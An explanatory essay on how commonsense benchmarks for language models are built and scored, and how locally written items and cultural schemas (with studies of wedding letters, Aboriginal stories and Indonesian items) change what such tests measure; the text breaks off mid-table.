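# Cultural grounding of commonsense benchmarks: how locally written stories and practices change what a language model is tested on

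## What does a commonsense benchmark test, and how is one made?

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions about everyday situations. Researchers use it to score and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. Each question, or item, describes something ordinary, such as a man losing his balance on a ladder, and offers two or more answers. The benchmark's makers decide in advance which answer is right, and these decisions form the answer key. A model's score is the share of items on which its choice matches the key.

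The format is easy to describe. The knowledge behind it is much harder to pin down.

### What counts as common sense

*What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found that almost every recent work traces its idea of common sense to a 2004 description, the millions of basic facts and understandings "possessed by most people". Examples are that lemons are sour and that to open a door you usually turn the knob first. People seldom say or write such things because the listener already knows them.

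Definitions of common sense differ on which population "most people" refers to. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) gives two definitions. One, from DARPA, the research agency of the US military, refers to abilities "shared by nearly all people". The other, from psychology, refers to what "the competent users of a language" share, which is a smaller group. *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark covering more than a hundred languages, uses knowledge that the majority of people in a community have. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) follows a tradition in the human sciences that says a person has common sense only insofar as their beliefs coincide with those of their community. If that is right, every commonsense test reflects the beliefs of some community,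 whether or not its makers name one.

Much commonsense knowledge is the same everywhere. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, separate general commonsense (a biological mother is older than her child) from cultural commonsense, which one group takes for granted and another may not. For example, wedding dresses are typically red in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France, and people expect a visitor to bring a gift in Romania, Japan and Russia but not in the United States or Finland. Both kinds feel equally obvious to someone who grew up with them, which makes it hard for a test writer to tell them apart.

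Commonsense knowledge also differs from facts that people look up or learn at school. Do and colleagues estimate that about 27% of the items they sampled from CommonsenseQA, a popular benchmark, and 56% of those from its successor test such facts (one item asks whether electrons are smaller than mesons). The two features that best distinguished commonsense items were that people can learn the knowledge from their own experience and that it rests only on mutual belief. Both features depend on where a person lives and who lives around them.

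### Three formats

Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues introduced the Story Cloze Test in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016). They first built ROCStories, a collection of 49,255 five-sentence stories about daily life. To write them, they paid 932 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, an average of 26 cents a story. Each test item gives the first four sentences of such a story and two possible endings. In one item, Tom and Sheryl, who have been together for two years, go to a carnival. He wins her stuffed bears and buys her funnel cakes, and at the Ferris wheel he gets down on one knee. The right ending is that Tom asks Sheryl to marry him, and the wrong one is that he wipes mud off his boot.

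The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) has 1,000 questions, each of which gives one sentence and asks which of two options is its more plausible cause or result (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012, *SemEval-2012 Task 7*). For example, one question says that a man lost his balance on a ladder and asks whether, as a result, he fell off the ladder or climbed up it. Both options are possible, so the model has to choose the likelier one.

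*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical know-how. Each item gives a goal and two solutions, one of which works. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, the choices are to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, or to blow into a tin can and tie that. In roughly 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only a word or two.

### From a situation to an answer key

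Every item begins with a situation that somebody thought of. In pilots for ROCStories, workers wrote better stories when they chose their own topics than when topics were assigned. The stories therefore reflect what was on those workers' minds, such as a roommate assigned in the first year of college or a first credit card that leaves a graduate $10,000 in debt. The instructions encouraged similar subjects by showing workers example stories, including one about a family beach house lost to a hurricane. One worker wrote 3,057 of the stories, about one in sixteen, so one person's daily life can have a large influence on a corpus of this size.

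Bisk and colleagues had the same problem with objects. When they let people write freely, nearly everyone wrote about kitchen or garage tools, such as forks and knives or hammers and drills. Even these reflect a particular kind of home, one with a garage and a drill. To widen the range, they prompted each writer with a project from instructables.com, a do-it-yourself site. This added a good deal of variety, but the objects now came from the hobbies of one website's users.

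Next the writer supplies the right answer, which a custom can decide without anyone noticing. In the Ferris wheel story, a proposal and a muddy boot are both physically plausible reasons for a man to kneel. The proposal is the right ending because the writer, and every reader who agreed, knew what it means when a man kneels in front of his girlfriend at the end of a romantic day. In an item from Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, someone knocks on a neighbour's door and the right answer is "My neighbor invited me in", but how likely that is depends on the neighbourhood. What readers take for granted also shapes how they understand a story.

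The writer then adds a distractor, a wrong answer that has to look plausible, which writers find the hardest part. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) explains that a COPA distractor should relate to the premise but have no clear causal link to it, so that a program cannot succeed by noticing which words tend to occur together. For example, if the premise is that a man fell unconscious, the right cause is that an assailant struck him on the head, and the distractor is that the assailant took his wallet.

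When distractors are weak, a program can often pick the right answer without reading the question, as happened with Story Cloze. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) note that, without reading the story, programs of the time could pick the right ending in about 72% of cases and people could in 78%. In one of their sample items, the right ending is "Bob had a great time" and the wrong one is "Bob stopped talking to those friends". Most people would guess the first without knowing anything about Bob. PIQA's makers used a filtering program to remove items whose right answer could be picked out from the answers alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can still often answer questions from popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question.

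Finally, other people check each item, and the answer they agree on goes into the answer key. For COPA, two people answered all 1,000 questions, and the makers replaced the 26 on which they disagreed. For Story Cloze, three workers judged each story with each of its endings, and the makers kept an item only if all three accepted the right ending and marked down the wrong one. That cut 13,500 items to 3,742. Human performance on the test is 100% because the makers had already removed every item on which people disagreed.

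Checking catches mistakes, but it also removes items that depend on knowledge the checkers lack. PIQA dropped items with low agreement, often because they relied on specialist vocabulary such as woodworking terms, and that seems right for a test of common sense. An item about a cooking pot that every household in one region owns would presumably be dropped too if the checkers lived somewhere else. Checkers also don't question a custom they share with the writer, like the kneeling. And two or three people can't settle what a whole community thinks. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of a benchmark's answer key.

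### Scoring by probability and scoring by reply

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A tester can therefore score a model without asking it a question. The tester adds each option separately to the end of the situation and records the probability the model assigns to each token in the option. The probability of the whole option is the product of these numbers. Since such products are tiny, testers add the logarithms instead. The resulting log-probability is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the option.

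Raw totals favour short options, because every extra token lowers the sum. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe the common correction, which is to divide by length:

score of an option = log P(option | situation) ÷ length of the option

They measure length in characters, while *Global PIQA* uses bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. An invented example item is "The rice burned. What was the cause of this?"

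| Option | Characters | Log-probability | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook forgot the pot on the fire. | 36 | −18 | −0.50 |
| The cook was hungry. | 20 | −14 | −0.70 |

The hungry cook sentence has the higher raw total, and the gap of 4 in natural logarithms makes it about 55 times as probable as the forgotten pot sentence. When the totals are divided by length, the forgotten pot sentence scores higher, so the same model gets the item right.

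Besides length, the result can be skewed because some options are probable whatever the question is. Qian and colleagues also test a correction that subtracts an option's probability without the question. This could matter quite a lot for local items, because a right answer naming a dish that rarely appears in the model's training text starts at a disadvantage, however well it fits the situation.

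In the other method, the tester writes out the situation with labelled options, the model writes a reply, and a short program searches the reply for the chosen label. Roemmele and Gordon had models complete a sentence beginning "The more plausible result is Alternative" and looked for a 1 or a 2 in the next few tokens. *Global PIQA* lets a model write up to 2,048 tokens before its answer is extracted. Testers often have to use this method because many companies' interfaces do not reveal log-probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Scoring replies adds noise, because results depend on the wording of the prompt and the search program misreads some replies.

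In an intermediate method, the tester shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. This choice can change scores considerably. On a set of school science questions, nearly all with four options, Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, scored 50.1% when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts and 72.4% when they used letters. Falcon-7B, another 2023 model, fell from 40.2% to 25.9% with the same change. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two setups that differed in this and several other choices, and the second ranking largely reversed the first.

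That 25.9% is about the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A score is meaningful only in relation to chance. Qian and colleagues describe a rescaling that sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1, by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and chance. A score of 70% becomes 0.4 on a two-option test and 0.6 on a four-option test. Small tests also give less precise scores. On 100 two-option items, a model that guesses every time will usually score between 40% and 60%.

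In 2012 the best systems scored between 60% and 65% on COPA, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. By 2019 the best score was almost 85%, and Roemmele and Gordon measured 97.6% for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. They add that COPA's questions have long been online, so models may have been trained on them.

### Three routes into other languages

All three benchmarks were first written in English. There are three ways to produce such a test in another language, and the carnival story can illustrate each one.

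Translating a benchmark changes the words but keeps the situations, so Tom still buys funnel cakes and kneels at the Ferris wheel. XCOPA and XStoryCloze are translations of COPA and the Story Cloze Test, and nearly all prominent multilingual benchmarks were made the same way, according to *Global PIQA*. Translation is cheap and yields the same items in every language, but even a faithful translation can turn a good item into a bad one.

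Localisation goes a step further and replaces the details. The couple get local names, the carnival becomes a local fair, and the funnel cakes become whatever the stalls there sell. The plot stays, so somebody still has to notice that the answer hangs on the kneeling and ask whether people in the new setting propose that way. (Researchers use the word loosely. *Global PIQA* also applies it to CMMLU and IndoMMLU, Chinese and Indonesian counterparts of an English exam-style test called MMLU.)

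In the third route, members of a community write new situations, answers and distractors from their own daily life instead of starting from English items, and other speakers of the language check them. *Global PIQA* has 100 two-option items written this way in each of 136 language varieties. Its makers asked for items that an average native speaker would know how to answer, and encouraged writers to draw on local foods, everyday objects, customs and folklore. They count about 60% of the resulting items as culturally specific. Scores are harder to compare across languages, because a score in Tamil and a score in Azerbaijani come from different questions of unknown relative difficulty. For that reason the makers also wrote 103 four-option items in English, as culturally neutral as they could make them, and had them translated into 131 varieties.

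## Does a reader's culture change how people understand a story?

Writing test items locally makes sense only if people from different communities understand the same everyday situation differently. Psychologists tested this on human readers decades before there were language models to test. Their experiments also show how easily such studies can go wrong.

### Schemas and a retold ghost story

The best-known experiment is by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described it in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He asked Cambridge students to read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale, and retell it from memory. In one version of the experiment, the same person retold the tale several times over a long period. In another, each person retold the previous person's version. Bartlett chose the tale partly because it was so far from the students' own culture. Its style was unusual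 to them, and its episodes seemed unconnected.

Mercier and Kalampalikis (2019), in *Repeated reproduction*, summarise how the story changed when students retold it. The retellings were shorter and rarely kept the original style or rhythm, and the students changed events so that they seemed more familiar. The retellings made more sense to an English reader than the original did, because the students had explained away its odd parts.

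Bartlett's explanation was that people understand and remember through schemas. A cultural schema is a set of expectations about a kind of event, such as a wedding, that a person learns from their community. Steffensen and Colker (1982), in *The Effect of Cultural Knowledge on Memory and Language*, describe a schema as a structure with slots that a story's details fill. If the story leaves a slot empty, the reader fills it with the usual value and may later mistake it for something the story said. In their study, fifteen American women heard a story in which a mother takes her sick son to the doctor, and six of them "remembered" that the mother first phoned for an appointment, which the story never mentions.

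Mercier and Kalampalikis repeated Bartlett's experiment in French with 18 pairs of people, who met twice to reconstruct the tale together. They also found that its strangeness made it harder to understand. Other work has pointed out that Bartlett's theory predicts people will remember a story fairly well if it fits their schemas, although he is often misread as having shown that memory is always unreliable. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* (2022) tested this prediction with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a well-known urban myth, which survived a chain of five retellings better than "The War of the Ghosts" did, though not perfectly. People also recalled more for a strict audience than for a lenient one, so part of the loss in such experiments probably comes from how carefully people think they have to retell the story.

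None of this proves that culture caused the difference, because "The War of the Ghosts" may be hard for anyone to remember. A 1978 experiment by Kintsch and Greene has the same problem. American college students recalled more of the important content of a Grimm fairy tale than of an Apache folk tale, but Steffensen and Colker point out that the Apache tale may have had a more difficult structure. When only one group reads both stories, researchers can't tell whether readers remembered less of one because it was unfamiliar or because it was difficult.

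### Two weddings, two groups of readers

The solution is a crossed design, which adds a second group for whom the familiar and unfamiliar texts are swapped, and has both groups read both texts. Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson (1978) used this design in *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension*. (The journal version came out in 1979 and spells the second name Joag-dev.) Indian and American adults read two similarly structured letters, one about an Indian wedding and the other about an American one. After each letter, they did an unrelated task to clear their short-term memory, then wrote the letter out as exactly as they could. The researchers had divided the letters into idea units, most of them about a clause long, and counted how many each reader recalled correctly.

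Each group read its own letter faster and recalled significantly more of it. Readers also added details to their own letter that fitted the occasion. They made more serious distortions of the foreign letter, often replacing a custom with a similar one from home.

Steffensen (1981), in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*, reexamined these retellings to see whether readers kept the connections made by words like "because" and "since". Benchmarks such as COPA test similar connections by asking for the cause or result of an event. The American letter says it was surprising that the men were in such good shape, because they had been at a stag party until 3 a.m. on the Thursday. Eight Indian readers mentioned the party but left out its connection to the surprise. Americans did better at keeping the connection in three of the four sentences that depended on local customs.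 The difference was much smaller where anyone could follow the reasoning, as in a sentence saying that few of the groom's friends came because California was so far away. Results for the Indian letter were less clear, partly because readers mixed up two adjacent sentences.

Steffensen also had one Indian and one American woman read the start of the Indian letter a clause at a time and say what they made of it. The letter says that the groom's parents "did not create any problem in the wedding", even though he was their only son. The Indian reader found this natural. The groom's parents can make demands, so it is worth mentioning when parents with only one son don't. The American reader couldn't see why parents would create a problem at all. When she reached the part about the only son, she decided that he must have married beneath his station. Her reasoning was sound, but it didn't fit an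 Indian wedding.

The two readers also differed on another sentence in the letter, "the marriage was arranged only a month ago", which could mean that the families chose the couple or just that somebody organised the event. The American saw both meanings immediately, while the Indian woman said she hadn't thought of it as anything but an arranged marriage. These are only two readers, but their responses suggest that people who share a schema with the writer can fail to notice that a sentence depends on it.

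Steffensen and Colker repeated the crossed design with 15 Aboriginal women from a settlement in Australia's Northern Territory and 15 American women from Illinois. Each woman listened to two 346-word stories and retold them aloud. In the Western story, a boy falls ill, probably from a bad egg sandwich. In the Aboriginal story, a spirit animal leaves bones in a man's body. A native doctor brushes them out, and other men cut their arms to give the patient blood, which he drinks. American women recalled the drinking of blood as a transfusion, and one said that the healer had removed animals from the patient, apparently thinking of parasites. One Aboriginal woman thought the boy in the Western story was ill because he was starving.

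The published averages work out at roughly these numbers of idea units recalled:

| | Western story (98 units) | Aboriginal story (114 units) |
|---|---|---|
| American women | 26 | 17 |
| Aboriginal women | 14 | 15 |

A tester who used only the Western story would conclude that the American women remembered stories much better. With the Aboriginal story, the gap shrinks from 12 units to 2.

Some simple algebra shows why both texts are necessary. Suppose that a group's score is the sum of its general ability at the task, the easiness of the text, and a bonus *f* if the text comes from its own culture. Then for groups A and B:

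(A on A's text − A on B's text) − (B on A's text − B on B's text) = 2*f*

Ability and easiness cancel out, leaving only the bonus. In the table this gives (26 − 17) − (14 − 15) = 10, so the bonus averages about 5 idea units. The formula doesn't determine how the bonus is split between the two groups, and here nearly all the change is on the American side. Steffensen and Colker give two reasons for this. The Aboriginal women already knew a lot about Western medicine, so the Western story wasn't very foreign to them. Some were also embarrassed to retell the Aboriginal story, probably because Westerners have so often ridiculed such beliefs.

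### The lunch queue

Indian and American weddings are very different, so it is less obvious that culture would also change how a story is understood by children who live in one country and watch the same television. *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues, 1981) tested this with "sounding", or "playing the dozens". In this game of ritual insults, found mostly among Black boys in American cities, players try to win over an audience with the cleverest insult.

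Their first experiment had 186 eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old: 55 Black pupils in Chicago, 70 white pupils in Chicago and 61 white pupils in a small Illinois town. Each pupil read a 495-word letter in which a boy describes his day at school. In the lunch queue he is bumped from behind and nearly knocks over two boys. One of them turns round and tells him, with a racial slur, that he belongs at the back. Everyone laughs, and they laugh harder when he answers with a joke about roaches in the other boy's house. More pupils join in until the gym teacher comes over to calm things down. The pupils in the experiment summarised the letter, and two judges sorted the summaries by whether they described a fight or verbal play.

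Black pupils were more likely than white pupils to describe verbal play, but more of them described a fight than play. The researchers interviewed another 31 pupils to find out why. The bump and the near fall suggested physical aggression, and together with the slur they suggested a racial confrontation. The researchers removed all three. They also removed slang terms for the game so that the result wouldn't depend on whether a pupil knew a particular word. In the new version, boys who are bored in the queue trade jokes about how ugly they are.

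A second experiment used this letter with Black pupils in Memphis and white pupils in rural Illinois, 96 in all after the researchers dropped nine who hadn't paid attention. The judges sorted the pupils' accounts as follows:

| Experiment | Pupils | Fight | Verbal play | Unclear or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 1 | White | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| 2 | Black | 0% | 30% | 70% |
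| 2 | White | 22% | 10% | 68% |

The revision got rid of the fight reading among Black pupils, but it hardly raised the share who clearly described verbal play. Most accounts in both groups were too vague to classify. Results were clearer on a separate task, in which pupils rated statements that were not in the letter from 1 (the letter has these words) to 4 (the letter doesn't say or imply this). In the second experiment, Black pupils rated statements about joking closer to the letter than statements about fighting (2.2 against 3.0), while white pupils rated statements about fighting closer (2.2 against 2.8). When asked why the onlookers laughed, 43% of white pupils and 15% of Black pupils said it was because there was a fight.

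As Steffensen acknowledges, this was not a balanced comparison, because no matching text favoured the white pupils. One could argue that they found the letter difficult for reasons other than their background. One Black pupil, on hearing that white children had thought the letter was about a fight, asked, "What's the matter? Can't they read?" But general difficulty would be more likely to produce thin, confused retellings than one particular wrong story, and in the first experiment the white pupils' summaries contained more of the letter's information, so background seems the better explanation.

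### What a wrong answer can mean

That boy drew the same conclusion testers usually draw about children like him. Reynolds and colleagues describe a study by Nix and Schwarz, who asked ten inner-city high school students to explain their answers on a reading test. The answers were often wrong by the answer key but generally made sense given what the students assumed.

An invented COPA-style item based on the wedding letter could read: "The groom's parents did not ask for a dowry. What happened as a result?" The options are that the bride's parents felt relieved or that they worried about a request for a scooter. In the letter, they worried. Someone who doesn't know how such negotiations go will probably choose relief, and the tester will learn very little from that answer about the person's ability to reason from cause to effect.

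Experts seem to be bad at finding such items by reading through a test. Reynolds and colleagues report a statistical check of the Metropolitan, a standard American reading test, that used answers from 30,000 Black and white children to find items on which one group did worse than its total score would predict. Two items were consistently biased against Black fifth- and sixth-graders. Other researchers, who had read the test looking for cultural bias, picked out five different items as probably biased. All five did show some bias, but the researchers had missed the two worst. One of the two they missed was about the Friendly Islands, which Captain Cook named for "the character of their people", and asked what "character" meant. Most white children chose "nature", which was scored as correct, while Black children frequently chose "style", a word with a wider everyday use in Black communities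 and arguably a better fit.

The statistical method has its own weakness because it uses the total score to measure ability. If most of a test favours one culture, the total score does too, and the bias in any single item looks smaller than it is. A crossed design avoids this problem because it includes texts from both cultures.

### From human readers to language models

Much of this evidence is about memory, and that part doesn't transfer to language models. A model answering a story cloze item has all four sentences in its input when it chooses an ending, so it doesn't have to recall them, and embarrassment about a story doesn't affect its answer. The habit of filling in what the text leaves out, like the phone call to the doctor, could transfer.

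People also learn schemas differently from models, by living in one community, or perhaps two or three. A model learns them from text written by people in a great many communities, so it may well have learned about both kinds of wedding. The American reader was a third of the way through the Indian letter before she decided, somewhat arbitrarily, that the wedding was Indian. A current model would presumably recognise the names Meena and Prema as Indian straight away. A model may therefore be less likely to lack a schema than to use the wrong one when the text gives few clues.

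The crossed design is hardest to carry over to language models. Giving one model an American set of items and an Indian set repeats Kintsch and Greene's experiment, because there is only one kind of reader. If the model does worse on the Indian set, that set may be foreign to it or may just be harder. A second model with the opposite background would help, but models trained mainly on one community's text usually differ in size and quality too. A more practical option is to have people from both communities answer both sets. If Indians do as well on the Indian items as Americans do on the American ones, and each group does worse on the other's, the tester can reasonably think the sets are about equally hard for the people they describe.

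## Where in a test item does cultural knowledge sit?

Comparing how readers from two communities answer the same items can show that an item depends on the reader's background, but not which part of the item causes this. Any part can require cultural knowledge, including parts that don't look local.

### The parts of an item

*COPAL-ID* (Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues, 2023) is an Indonesian counterpart of COPA that five people familiar with life in Jakarta wrote from scratch. In one item, a kindergarten child is about to leave for school. The correct continuation has the child kiss the parents' hands, a common sign of respect in Indonesia, and the distractor has the child wait for the school bus. Jakartans can rule out the bus because school buses are rare in Indonesia, but many Americans would probably pick it. The item contains no local words, but it depends on a local norm and on a distractor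 that would be the right answer somewhere else.

Names and objects are the most visible local details but often the least important. In a story about a man falling off a ladder, it makes no difference whether he is called Tarya or Tom. An object matters when the answer depends on how or when people use it. In another item by Wibowo and colleagues, someone is hungry late at night and goes out for either *nasi kucing* or *nasi uduk*. Both are rice dishes, but people usually eat nasi kucing as a late dinner and nasi uduk for breakfast.

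A local term can hide an ordinary situation. One item says that a man has updated his KK and asks whether he did so because he got married or finished college. A KK is the document that lists the members of an Indonesian household. Anyone who learns that can answer the question, but explaining every word of the school item wouldn't help an American.

Items also rely on schemas, like those readers brought to the wedding letters. Lebaran, the holiday at the end of Ramadan, empties Jakarta's streets because so many residents travel to their home towns. A reader who knows only that Lebaran is a big festival might well expect crowds.

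Politeness is easier to miss because it can depend on a single pronoun. Javanese speakers use a casual register, Ngoko, with friends and a formal one, Krama, with people of higher status, such as parents or bosses. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in 20 Indonesian languages, gives the example of "me", which is *aku* in Ngoko and *kula* in Krama. The wrong choice can sound impolite or awkward. An item could describe a boy who says "aku" to his grandfather and ask why his mother corrects him. An English translation would remove the clue, since both words become "me". *mCSQA* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) gives a Japanese item that asks which word old people use for themselves. All five options translate as "me".

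Even native speakers don't all share this knowledge. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) notes that some Javanese speakers don't understand Krama and that fewer and fewer can use it. It also cites a finding that the Javanese spoken in different cities in central and eastern Java can differ in more than half its vocabulary. An item that depends on Krama would test something that only some Javanese speakers know.

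A weak distractor can make the local knowledge in an item irrelevant. One draft by Wibowo and colleagues asked why Jakarta goes quiet at Lebaran. The right answer was that people had gone to their home towns, and the distractor was that there was a parade. They rejected the item because parades are never quiet, so anyone could answer correctly without knowing that people travel home for Lebaran.

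The last place where culture can enter is the answer key, where it is hardest to see. In another rejected draft, the question was where a person who wants to pray on a Sunday goes, the answer was church, and the distractor was a *vihara*, a Buddhist temple. Viharas hold Sunday services too, so the key reflected the habits of one religious group. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional differences within India, similarly argues that well-known English benchmarks such as CommonsenseQA record answers that vary by culture as if they were single facts.

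### Two definitions of a culturally specific item

Wibowo and colleagues give each item at least one of three labels. "Local terminology" covers Indonesian foods, places, public figures, ceremonies and abbreviations. "Language" mostly covers non-literal expressions, such as *gigit jari*, "biting one's fingers", which means being helpless. "Culture" covers customs and norms that don't follow immediately from a term or an expression. Connecting Lebaran with empty streets counts as culture, but connecting Lebaran Haji, the feast of sacrifice, with the slaughter of animals doesn't, because the name already implies it.

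Of the 559 items, 367 are labelled terminology, 282 culture and 106 language, and many have more than one label. In one item, a child gets into UI, one of Indonesia's top universities, and the whole family eats either yellow rice or nasi uduk. UI and the two dishes are terms, and serving yellow rice at celebrations is a custom. The models that Wibowo and colleagues tested in 2023 did best on the language items and worst on the culture items, so the labels seem to mark different kinds of difficulty.

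The makers of *Global PIQA* mark an item as culturally specific if it meets one of three criteria:

- It contains a word that doesn't translate well into English, such as the name of a local dish or brand.
- It describes a particular holiday, tradition, piece of folklore or saying.
- Its right answer probably varies by region, as with traffic rules or social norms.

Names of people and cities don't count as cultural knowledge. Neither do ingredients with common English names, such as rice or beans, because the makers wanted to avoid marking items as cultural based on stereotypes about who eats what. They also accepted the judgement of writers who had marked their own items.

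Many items would meet both definitions, some only one, and a few neither. The table applies the stated rules to five cases. The judgements are interpretations of those rules, not published labels.

| What the item depends on | Wibowo and colleagues | *Global PIQA* |
|---|---|---|
| Children kiss their parents' hands before school | Counts as culture | Counts, because the norm varies by region |
| *Polisi tidur*, literally "sleeping police", means a speed bump | Counts as language and local terminology | Probably missed, because "speed bump" is a good translation |
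| Who a local public figure is | Counts as local terminology | The name alone doesn't count |
| Jakarta is quiet at Lebaran, with a parade as the distractor | Rejected as too easy | Counts, because it describes a holiday |
| A boy says *aku* to his grandfather | Probably missed, because the word is literal | Probably missed, because the translation is "me" |

The speed bump example shows a weakness in defining local words by how they translate. One of *Global PIQA*'s main authors, a native English speaker, marked the items by reading English translations, most of them done by machine at that stage, so anything the translation smoothed over was hard to notice. The criterion also hardly applies to items written in English, which need no translation, even when they mention local food such as the funnel cakes in the carnival story. Only 13% of the benchmark's English items count as culturally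 specific, compared with all of its Indonesian ones. Some of that gap may be real, but some probably comes from using English as the standard.

The more important difference is between an item that mentions something local and one that requires local knowledge. *Global PIQA* used its marks as a coarse filter to choose more local items for the final set, and it acknowledges that many marked items can be solved from the rest of the context. Wibowo and colleagues label an item even if its only local element is a food name, so their labels don't guarantee that it requires local knowledge either. But they also told writers to make the wrong option obvious to natives and hard for foreigners to guess. That rule is much closer to what a test of cultural knowledge needs than either set of labels.

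### Recording practices as a graph

Test writers' knowledge of local practices usually appears only in the items they write. Another approach is to record the practices first. In *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) tried this with people in the United States and India. They started from ATOMIC, an earlier collection of if-then rules about 24,000 everyday events, which did not distinguish between cultures.

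The study covers six rituals: birth, coming of age, weddings, funerals, New Year and birthdays. All six have names that people in both countries understand, unlike Passover, which is specific to Jewish communities. Respondents first said where and when the ritual happens, how long it lasts and who the most important people are. They then answered questions, adapted from ATOMIC, about what each of those people intends and needs to do before the ritual, what they use during it, and what they do and feel afterwards.

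Each answer becomes one link in a graph. The ritual or the person is at one end, the answer is at the other, and the question is the label on the link. A colour shows which country the answer came from, and answers that both groups gave share a colour of their own. The types of link go beyond ATOMIC's, and several of them concern the event as a whole, such as its length. Some of the differences were large:

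| Question | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a wedding last? | A few hours | Several days |
| How many people take part? | Fewer than 100 | Several hundred |
| Who matters most after the couple? | The bride's mother | The groom's mother |
| What occupies the bride? | Planning, the dress | Customs, getting to know the groom's family and possibly the groom |
| How long does a funeral last? | A few hours | 13 days |

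A record like this could help a test writer choose both the answer and the distractor. An invented item might say that Anil's cousin is getting married and ask whether he should keep an afternoon or most of a week free. If the wedding is in India, most of a week is correct, and an afternoon, the American answer, is a distractor that some people would readily choose. The graph also shows the writer that the item has to say where the wedding is.

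The atlas is only a pilot, though. It has 77 responses, as few as five per ritual in each country, and Acharya and colleagues say this is too little for a quantitative analysis. They used nationality to stand for culture, and 17 of the responses came from native speakers of Tamil but only seven from native speakers of Hindi, so the Indian sample leans towards one part of the country. The design also excludes practices found in only one community, because it needs rituals that everyone can compare. More recently, *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracted a graph of cultural commonsense from language models. This avoids the need for surveys, but the graph records what models have learned about a community instead of what its members say.

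### Gudeg and ngarambét

*Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) gives two example story cloze items, one in Javanese and one in Sundanese, both major local languages of Indonesia. The items contain a lot of local detail, but it isn't obvious how much of it a test taker needs to answer correctly.

The Javanese item is about gudeg, a traditional dish from Yogyakarta. According to its four sentences, cooks simmer young jackfruit in coconut milk for hours and usually serve it with *krecek*, eggs and shredded chicken, and people eat it in the morning or on special occasions. The right ending is that the dish has been passed down through generations and become part of the city's food heritage. The wrong ending is that gudeg "is usually deep-fried in hot oil and served spicy".

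A reader needs to know almost nothing about Java to answer this item. According to the second sentence, gudeg cooks for hours in coconut milk, which rules out deep-frying. The reader only has to infer that a "traditional" dish has been around for generations. The answer would be just as clear if the local words were replaced with invented ones, so that *blick* was a traditional dish from a place called Harmon. The item also reads more like an encyclopaedia entry than a story, because nobody does anything in it and there is no sequence of events to complete.

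The Sundanese item has a character, Mang Tarya, who goes to his rice field to do *ngarambét*. A lot of wild grass has come up that could harm the rice. In the story, farmers do one round of ngarambét thirty days after *tandur* (planting) and another, called *mindo*, fifty days after planting. The right ending is that ngarambét is meant to clear wild grass from the field, and the wrong ending is that it "is done before harvest".

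The ending marked wrong is also true, since a farmer who weeds thirty and fifty days after planting is weeding before the harvest. The writer may have meant *just* before the harvest, which would be wrong, and someone who grows rice would perhaps read it that way. Other readers have to choose between two true sentences by deciding which one finishes the story better. Local knowledge therefore helps a little here, but only because the distractor is carelessly worded.

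Cultural knowledge isn't needed to choose the right ending, because the story has already mentioned the wild grass. In the Sundanese text, the word *jukut* appears in the story and in the right ending but not in the wrong one, and a simple program could use that overlap. Pranida and colleagues tried a method that picks the ending that shares more words with the story. On stories by native speakers, it got 72% right in Javanese and 56% in Sundanese, where chance is 50%. The Javanese figure in particular suggests that the wrong endings in many items are too different from the story.

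Pranida and colleagues' checks wouldn't necessarily catch this. For each story written by a native speaker, a second native speaker had to pick the right ending, which removes ambiguous items but can't show whether an outsider would pick it too. Cultural relevance was judged by whether a story contained fitting norms, values or symbols, and the gudeg story clearly does. Raters also found relevance hard to judge. When two people rated Javanese stories written by models, their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

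### One field, three items

These examples suggest a distinction between three kinds of item. In some, a local name decorates a general situation, as in the gudeg story. Others ask for a local fact, such as what a word means or when people eat a dish. In the third kind, the test taker has to know a local practice and then work something out from it, as with the yellow rice: UI is a top university, so getting in is good news, so the family will celebrate, and yellow rice is what people eat at celebrations. The difference is easier to see when the situation stays the same, so here are three invented items about Mang Tarya's field:

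| Kind of item | Question | Right answer | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local name | Wild grass was choking the rice, so Mang Tarya spent the morning on ngarambét. What happened as a result? | The rice had more room to grow. | The rice had less room to grow. |
| Local fact | What do farmers do during ngarambét? | They weed the rice field. | They plant the rice. |
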